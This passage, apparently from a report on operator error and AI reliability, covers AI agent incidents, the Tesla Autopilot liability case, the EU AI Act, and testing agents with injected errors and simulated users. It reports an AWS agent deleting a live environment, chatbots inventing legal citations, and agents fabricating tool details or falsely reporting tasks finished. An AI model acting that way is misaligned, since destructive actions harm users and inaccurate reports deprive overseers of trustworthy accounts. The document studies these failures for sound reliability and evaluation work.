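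It is harder to say what a trained peer would have done. If the Financial Times is right about the second incident, more than one engineer let an agent work without intervention, so this may have been ordinary practice at AWS. The public accounts don't include what training the engineers had, or whether they knew that Kiro would inherit their permissions. They also have too little detail about the original problem to judge whether a competent engineer would have considered deleting the environment.

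The act was probably foreseeable. AWS normally required a second approval, and Kiro asked for authorisation by default, so the company had evidently considered the danger of unwanted changes. The anonymous employee's comment supports this, although accidents often seem foreseeable in hindsight. An earlier incident of the same kind would be stronger evidence. Gizmodo says the other outage came first, but The Decoder doesn't give the order.

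Peer review was also a feasible safeguard, since AWS later made it mandatory. A colleague who saw a plan to delete a live environment would probably have objected, but might have seen only a vague description or approved it out of habit. Amazon has not said whether Kiro's default request for authorisation was switched on. If it was, the engineer may have approved the deletion. Otherwise, we would need to know who switched it off and why.

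On this evidence, the outage should count against AWS's whole system, including Kiro, its permissions and the approval process. Customers who couldn't see their cloud spending were affected regardless of which part had failed. The evidence doesn't settle how much should count against Kiro as a product. A company considering buying it would need to know whether the agent deleted a live environment with its default protections on.

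### Which errors should count

One argument for counting every foreseeable user error is that the maker can often prevent it for all users at once, whereas training has to reach each operator separately and even well-trained people make slips. If makers can exclude these errors from their results, they have less reason to redesign a confusing screen. An article in Defense AT&L (2014), a US defence acquisition magazine, argues that because nearly all hardware now contains software, reliability assessments should cover hardware, software, operators and how they depend on one another.

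The argument is especially strong for AI systems sold to the general public. A maker that invites people to give instructions in ordinary language should expect vague requests. Excluding the failures they cause would mean testing the product as if most of its customers gave precise instructions.

Counting every foreseeable error also avoids some arguments about causes. The Johner Institute gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. The user may have been careless or may not have known the difference, and people often debated such cases under an older edition of IEC 62366. The 2015 edition dropped the detailed classification of errors, partly because the categories weren't always clear or helpful. Investigators can count a failure before they agree on its cause, though they still need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

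But a score that includes operator errors depends on who took part in the test. In the 1,000-hour example, the system averaged 100 hours between failures. If more experienced operators had caused one failure instead of six, the same system would have averaged 200 hours. A buyer comparing two products could mistake a difference between the operators for a difference between the products.

Makers also have control over only some forms of incorrect use, as IEC 62366-1 recognizes. If every deliberate violation counted against them, they might add more restrictions and approval prompts, which would worsen approval fatigue.

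Foreseeability may also be too broad a test for AI. The Johner Institute says manufacturers would have to classify an action as reasonably foreseeable if it has occurred once. Almost any misuse of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have occurred once, so this rule would exclude very little. The institute also says an action's probability is crucial, which seems a more useful guide. A maker should give more weight to an error that one user in a hundred makes each week than to one that a single user has ever made, unless the rare error could be catastrophic.

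The objection about different operators is a good reason to describe the operators and report their failures separately, but those failures can still count toward the total. The objection about control is a better reason to exclude failures, but it mainly applies to deliberate acts that the maker could not reasonably have prevented, not to an untrained person's honest mistakes.

A scoring rule for the invoice agent could count any deletion that follows a vague request, even if the user approved it without being shown which files would go. It could exclude a deletion if the agent had clearly listed the files, warned that the user couldn't recover them, and required her to type the folder's name, provided that tests had shown that similar users understood the warning. Her employer should still include that deletion when estimating how many invoices it is likely to lose.

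## How law divides responsibility between user and maker

After a failure causes harm, a court has to decide who pays, and it can often divide the damages between the user and the maker. A test programme, by contrast, can settle in advance which failures count against a system.

### Comparative fault and defective design

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the blame, and each party bears that share of the damages. Suppose the lost invoices cost the office worker's employer $10,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the employer for the vague request and 40% to the agent's maker for a poor design. The employer recovers $4,000 from the maker.

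The maker's share depends on whether its product was defective. Florida courts use two tests for this, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended, or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee.
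- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

Both tests take foreseeable errors into account. But a maker isn't liable for every foreseeable accident, and it doesn't have to sell the safest possible design.

A user's error does not necessarily clear the maker, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. The injured person has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only factor or even the main one. The *Special Verdict Form* from a California case against Tesla over the death of a driver, Walter Huang, has separate questions on whether the car's design was a substantial factor in his death and whether his own negligence was, so a jury could answer yes to both.

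### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

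McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again.

The car, however, had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It didn't brake for any of them or warn him about them. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding it.

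Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main criticisms of the design: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already did not operate on unsuitable roads.

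Tesla replied that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use such features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. It also had a serious argument that Autopilot's design hadn't caused the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads wouldn't have prevented McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone in any car. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the design claim go to trial. She had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at that stage, and a jury could find that a better design would probably have kept McGee more attentive.

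The dispute about warnings depended on what McGee had understood. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everyone knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would "avoid crashes". Misjudging a system's limits in this way is one form of under-training. Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of consumers believed the name Autopilot meant the car could drive itself.

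The owner's manual warned that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that misuse could kill. McGee hadn't read it. In Florida, not reading a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, but a warning can also be defective because of where the maker puts it, and Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen. Messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered these closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention the danger of disobeying them.

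In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, it set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was therefore:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million in all. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled with him. The percentages of fault the jury assigned are a poor guide to how much each party paid.

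In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. If the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million.

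In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

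Even if the verdict survives, other juries may decide differently. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The Benavides case was the first such trial in which the victim was a bystander. Benavides and Angulo had made no error with the car, so jurors couldn't hold the driver's conduct against them.

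### Foreseeable misuse and the Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, looked for a pattern of driver inattention in 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. It concludes that a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Such misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

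NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out the time. The drivers had crashed despite satisfying Tesla's own checks on their engagement. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that worked in a wide range of conditions. It criticised the name "Autopilot" too, because other makers generally preferred words such as "assist".

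This is good evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, but it doesn't show that Teslas crash more often with Autopilot on. NHTSA chose not to rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, because Tesla and its rivals learn of crashes in different ways and Tesla's data had gaps.

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, saying in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update which, according to the description Teslarati quotes, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and eventually suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. A similar suspension rule in 2019 might well have stopped McGee from using Autosteer before the crash, depending on how many strikeouts it allowed.

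By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (almost 99%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The installation rate doesn't show whether the update works, and NHTSA had opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024, after learning of 20 crashes in updated cars and running its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that drivers could readily reverse it. A safeguard that drivers can decline or turn off is least effective for those who most need it. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

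### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have been much less willing to divide the blame when a lawyer files citations that an AI system invented. The leading early case is Mata v. Avianca, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline had cited decisions that ChatGPT made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and relied on its answer that it was. Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the lawyers for standing by the citations after the court questioned them.

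Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of such decisions. It had an estimated 712 entries in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill. Part of the rise may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented cases.

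Penalties often go beyond a fine. Charlotin lists a May 2026 case in which a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000, made the lawyer send the order to the client and the bar, and required further legal education. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule amendment that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

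### Why the outcomes differ

The lawyer's professional duty to the court long predates chatbots and covers whatever the lawyer signs, whether a junior colleague or ChatGPT drafted it. McGee had a driver's duty to watch the road, and the jury held him mostly responsible for failing to do so. But he was an ordinary consumer, and Tesla sold him the car without requiring any training in Autopilot.

Checking is also much easier for the lawyer than for the driver. Looking up a case in a legal database takes minutes and can wait until the draft is finished. A driver has to supervise continuously, which people are bad at, and may get only seconds to react.

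A maker's claims about its product also affect how responsibility is divided. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars with Autopilot were "safer than human drivers", and the court treated such statements as evidence of what a consumer might reasonably believe. A lawyer who relies on a general chatbot has less of an excuse if the chatbot warns that it makes mistakes. A company that sells legal research software on a promise of reliable citations would be in a weaker position than the chatbot's maker. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues which found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

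Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked, and a chatbot's maker could have the software check each citation against a database. But in a sanctions hearing, the judge is deciding whether the lawyer broke the court's rules, not whether the chatbot was well designed. The chatbot's maker isn't a party, so a sanction doesn't establish that the maker did nothing wrong. The client might have a separate claim against the lawyer, and the lawyer could in principle try to recover some of the loss from the maker.

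### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives makers and professional users duties that apply before anyone is hurt. It calls the maker a "provider" and an organisation that uses the system in its work a "deployer". Someone who uses AI only for personal purposes isn't a deployer.

Article 3 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Medical-device standards define it similarly, but Article 3's reference to other systems also covers cases such as one company's agent passing a bad instruction to another's.

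The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. Where risks remain, providers must add controls and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider what knowledge and training they can expect deployers to have. Finally, they must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

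Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them shortly before many were due to start in August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

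| Rule | Who must follow it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Risk management and design for human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Following instructions, monitoring and competent oversight | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
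| New Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The 2024 wording of Article 4, the literacy rule, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who use AI know enough to use it. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus, in November 2025, would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. An employer should therefore check the current text before relying on the 2024 wording.

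The invoice agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, because filing invoices isn't one of the listed uses. The office worker's employer would have to consider her AI literacy, but the Act's rules on risk management and human oversight wouldn't require the agent's maker to add a stop button. These rules also mostly don't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval laws.

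The new Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even without proof of negligence. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introductory text says this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as losing concentration while using machinery. It also says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

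A case like Benavides could end differently under this directive. When a defect and a third party's act both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced. If the court found Autopilot defective, the manufacturer would owe the bystanders full compensation, not a third of it, and could then try to recover part of the money from the driver. If the driver himself were injured, the court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his fault.

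The directive also covers the destruction of data, but only data that people don't use professionally. If an agent permanently deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. A company that lost its invoices would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame an automated system's failure on the nearest person, even when that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

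One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them little practice.

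Elish's argument fits the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the second shootdown, although the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. It fits McGee less well, because he only had to look up to avoid the crash. Tesla did try to place all the blame on him, but the jury didn't accept that. The argument hardly fits the lawyers in Mata, because they had full control over what they filed.

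The reply to Elish is that operators need duties to make them take care. Often the operator is the only person who can prevent a particular accident, or can do so with the least effort. A lawyer can check ten citations more easily than a developer can build a chatbot that never invents one. If the maker always paid, some users would check less. A manufacturers' association made a related argument in the Tesla appeal, saying the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

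An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives makers a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a financial interest in the outcome. Their arguments are compatible because comparative fault can give both the user and the maker a reason to take care.

Legal duties probably influence deliberate choices more than lapses of attention. McGee already had a strong reason to watch the road, since he could have died in a crash, and 23 strikeouts didn't change his habits. The threat of liability might have discouraged him from restarting Autopilot after each strikeout, but it would have done little once the phone was on the floor.

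A duty is also fair only if the operator can carry it out. The AI Act partly recognises this by requiring deployers to give training and authority to the people who oversee high-risk systems. The office worker's employer can reasonably expect her to read the list of files the invoice agent plans to delete if the agent shows it to her and waits. But if the agent deletes thousands of files before she can find the stop button, making her responsible for supervising it mainly gives the company someone to blame.

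## Testing with injected errors and simulated users

Error injection means deliberately introducing realistic operator errors during a test to see how the system responds. A test team can repeat the same error hundreds of times before anyone relies on the system.

### The procedure

To test the invoice agent, a team could follow these steps:

1. List what the operator does with the agent, including setting it up, approving its actions and stopping it.
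2. For each task, derive errors that a well-meaning person might plausibly make. Reason's slips, lapses, mistakes and violations make a useful checklist.
3. Turn each error into an exact change to the test that anyone can repeat.
4. Run the changed test beside a control that is identical except that it lacks the error.
5. Record task success, harm, detection and recovery in both.

| Operator's task | Plausible error | Change to the test |
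|---|---|---|
| Ask for a clear-out | Doesn't mention that the drafts have their own folder | Delete that sentence from the request |
| Name the folder | Names the current-business folder by a slip | Swap the folder names |
| Approve deletions | Approves without reading | Answer "yes" to every prompt |
| Set permissions | Ticks "full access", believing the agent needs it | Add the right to delete |
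| Suspend the agent before maintenance | Forgets | Leave the agent running |

Incident reports, support logs and transcripts of real sessions are probably the best sources of plausible errors, because a team that invents its own errors will tend to think of ones it has already guarded against.

The control matters because an agent sometimes fails even on a perfect request. Agents also give different results on identical inputs, so each version of the test needs many runs. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 control runs and in 72 of 100 runs with a missing fact. The missing fact appears to lower the success rate by 18 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 11 points.

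Harm means whatever the session destroyed, exposed or wrongly changed. Detection means whether the agent or the operator noticed the error, and how soon. Recovery means whether they put things right, and how long that took. A team that recorded only task success would count a deleted folder and an unfinished job as the same result.

A program that only checks whether the right files are gone could also penalise good behaviour. If the office worker names the wrong folder, the agent's best response may be to stop and ask, but the program will count this as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system should get credit for abstaining or calling in a person when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. They also recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, which is much easier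 if the team has kept its injected errors as a set it can rerun.

### Roots in dependability research

The method comes from research on dependable computing. In *To Err is Human* (2001), Aaron Brown and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that tests of a computer system's dependability should include its human operators. They injected a disk failure into a storage array and had people repair it. The operators made errors of their own, even on this simple task.

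ConfErr, a tool that Lorenzo Keller, Prasang Upadhyaya and George Candea presented in 2008, injects realistic mistakes into a program's configuration files and measures how the program reacts. It generates the mistakes using models of human error from psychology and linguistics. The three researchers used it to find serious flaws in the databases MySQL and Postgres, the Apache web server and two programs that look up internet addresses. They could also compare MySQL directly with Postgres, because they tested both with the same kinds of mistake.

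Researchers testing AI systems, like those testing other software, have to choose between human operators and injected errors. Human operators make errors that no researcher thought of, but they are expensive to employ and never repeat a session exactly. A tool like ConfErr can repeat an error a thousand times, but only if somebody has included that kind of error in its model.

Pan and colleagues list error injection as a form of accelerated testing. To learn how a machine wears out, engineers often run it hotter or harder than normal so that it fails sooner. Similarly, a team that injects a rare error into every session will see far more failures than users will, so it has to correct for this before quoting a failure rate.

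### Fuzz, negative and combinatorial testing

DoD (2024), a US Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems, defines three other ways software testers can feed a system awkward input. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, but the definitions aren't specific to any kind of software.

- Fuzz testing generates random and unexpected inputs to look for vulnerabilities and assess robustness.
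- Negative testing intentionally supplies invalid or unexpected inputs to see how the system handles them.
- Combinatorial testing systematically tries the possible interactions between a system's input parameters.

Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes, but random text rarely resembles what an operator would type. An operator might type "Clear out the old invoices", a well-formed sentence that the agent could interpret in a harmful way.

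Negative testing comes closer, since a tester can deliberately choose bad inputs. But it usually focuses on inputs the system should reject, and many operator errors are valid inputs. For example, a spending cap of 5,000 dollars is a valid input to a purchasing agent, even if the operator meant 500.

Combinatorial testing suits set-up errors. Ten settings with three options each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair of options from different settings. These runs might reveal that the right to delete is dangerous only when automatic approval is also on. However, the method gives a combination that operators choose every day the same weight as one that nobody would choose. It also covers only the parameters that somebody has listed, which are unlikely to include a fact the office worker forgot to mention.

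The DoD manual also calls for an independent set of test data that allows for erroneous inputs and that testers don't share with developers. Testers of an agent have the same reason to withhold some of the injected errors from its developers, who could otherwise make the agent handle those particular errors but not similar ones.

### Simulated users

A tester can inject some errors by editing a single message. Other errors develop over a conversation, because the operator's next action depends on what the agent just did. Testers often reproduce these with a simulated user, a program, usually a language model, that plays the operator.

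*VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, describes the user's profile, goal and information in the model's instructions. It can also give the simulated user tools, such as one for cancelling an order. A tester could inject an omission by removing a fact from the user's information, or a mistaken belief by replacing a true statement with a false one.

In most tests the simulated user can only talk. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent and the user must both act. It extends τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop to change a booking or an order. In the new part, the agent works for a telephone company and can look up and change the customer's account. The simulated customer has a mock phone, with 15 functions for reading its state and 15 for changing it. If airplane mode is on, the agent has to get the customer to turn it off.

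Every task combines several small faults. For each fault, the researchers specified how to create it, which actions fix it and how to check that the phone works afterwards. Combining the faults produced 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected a balanced set of 114. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of these, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks.

Barres and colleagues also gave the agent a written summary of the problem and full control of the phone, to measure how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. When the customer held the phone instead, the success rate was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. These customers generally followed instructions, so the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of guiding someone rather than the customer's own errors.

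Barres and colleagues also varied the customer. The "easy" one was a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills, and the "hard" one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who was anxious about technology. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. They did no better with a customer who had no description than with the librarian, so leaving out the description doesn't produce a neutral user. Each task had only one type of customer, so differences between the tasks may explain part of these results. The librarian also differs from the administrator in age, knowledge and temperament, so the test can't separate the effects of these traits.

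Simulated users also make unintended errors. Annotators who read conversations from the three parts of the benchmark found that the simulated customer had broken its instructions or made another error in 16% of the telephone conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The error made the task impossible in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the telephone conversations to the mock phone, because it limits what the customer can do and shows its state accurately.

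A simulator can follow its script more reliably without being more realistic, because a real customer may misread the screen or claim to have restarted the phone when she hasn't. To test how an agent handles such mistakes, a team could have the simulated customer report that airplane mode is off while the phone's record shows that it is on, and see whether the agent ever checks.

### Impatient, rambling and unclear users

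Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested agents with four kinds of difficult simulated user. The first asks for things the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system doesn't let users choose seats. The second wanders off the subject, the third gets angry when the agent fails or takes too long, and the fourth sends very short, half-finished messages. The researchers drew these behaviours from marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations.

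The table shows how often three of the five agents the researchers tested completed bookings for trains, restaurants and similar services. They ran 89 scenarios four times each, with a cooperative user as the control.

| Agent | Cooperative | Asks for unavailable services | Wanders off the subject | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
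| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

Users who wandered off the subject reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the control across all five agents and two benchmarks. Agents apologised much more to impatient users, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task. Incomplete messages led agents to make up details in the commands they sent to the booking system. GPT-4.1-mini handled each behaviour well separately, but on τ-bench its success rate fell from 45.5% with a cooperative user to 33.8% with one who was both impatient and rambling.

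This test probably understates the harm from an operator who never mentions a key fact, because even its "incomplete" users eventually supply all the necessary information. The researchers reran any conversation in which the simulator hadn't done so. The test also includes rudeness and small talk, which aren't operator errors by most definitions, although an agent that fails because of them will still fail in use.

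All of these agents are now old, and stronger ones may lose less performance. But size alone didn't guarantee smaller losses, and in some conditions the larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one. Li and colleagues found that newer models still do worse when a simulated user reveals a task in pieces.

Shim and colleagues also tried the simpler method of instructing a model to act as a difficult user. When simulated users both rambled and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of the bookings with this method, compared with 76.1% when separate programs generated the difficult behaviour. A team that relies on an instruction such as "act confused" may therefore overestimate how robust its agent is.

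### Simulated users compared with people

The most direct way to check a user simulator is to give people and simulators the same tasks with the same agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks from τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, up to 77.8%.

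Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users gave it a lower rate than people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism, so a low score doesn't prove that a simulated user is lifelike.

There is also reason to doubt the scoring. τ-bench checks whether the final database is exactly right, and people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. They also judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what users care about. But people can't see the database, so some may have believed an agent that wrongly reported it had finished. A test of operator error should record both the automatic score and the operator's own judgement, because an operator is unlikely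 to correct a failure she considers a success.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The study first showed that the agent's success rate depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference could easily exceed the difference between two competing agents.

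Results from simulated users were also misleading about which tasks were difficult. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American users. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their results in just five simulated runs. Some tasks landed in the extreme groups by chance and would have moved towards the middle on any repeat.

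The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users' results were closer to those of the first group. Chance is a less likely explanation for these differences than for those between countries, which weren't statistically significant. A company whose operators don't write like the simulator could therefore overestimate how well its agent will serve them.

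### Why simulators are too easy to work with

A simulated user usually starts with a complete, well-written account of what it wants and tends to pass it on to the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators put more specific details into each message than people do; a person might just ask for help with a return. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also stay patient with an agent that keeps getting things wrong, which may be because developers train the models to be helpful assistants.

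Simulated users are also more knowledgeable than real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who wanted an on-screen aiming aid for a video game and complained that it was "just like not updating". When a model played that user, its messages to the agent identified the faulty code and explained how to fix it. Messages containing code were 3.46 times as common from this simulator as from real users. The simulated patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues may have had a similar advantage.

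Finally, simulated users played by one model will differ less from one another than real people do in patience, vocabulary, and what they count as finished.

Simulated users can also be too easy to satisfy. One asked for a logo and banner for a video channel, and answered "perfect" both to an agent that delivered the images and to one that delivered only instructions for making them. Real operators accept bad work too, but in a test, simulated users should accept it about as often as people would, and for the same reasons.

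### Calibrating a simulator

To calibrate a simulator, a team needs transcripts from the kind of people who will operate the system. It can use these to measure how long people's messages are, how many of the necessary facts they give at the start, how often they ask questions and what they do after the agent fails. It can then adjust the simulator, for example by letting it reveal certain facts only when the agent asks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it, since a simulator could otherwise match the first set without behaving like other users.

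Making simulated users behave more like real people is difficult. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, researchers rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their own findings about how people behave. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but others moved further away, enough that the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Matching averages isn't enough either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues injected ten faults into simulated users to see whether the usual methods of judging simulators would detect them. The faults included changing the user's goal, dropping requirements and approving broken work. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they designed it in response to these gaps, so it still needs testing on faults someone else has chosen.

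One of the ten faults made the simulated users stop early, before they had properly checked the agent's work. The unmodified users had sent more messages than real people do, so this fault made the average conversation length more realistic. A team should therefore also compare individual sessions with the transcripts they imitate, and check that the simulated user keeps the same goal and requirements.

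The best simulator may depend on its purpose. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators using 351 real sessions. One simulator's ranking of agents agreed best with real users' reactions, but a different simulator behaved most like those users. A company choosing between two agents might prefer the first, while a company studying how its agent handles vague requests probably needs the second.

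Even a well-calibrated simulator needs to be checked against human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easier and harder tasks. The team should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend running the tasks with several simulators, which also helps, but the simulators may all be too polite.

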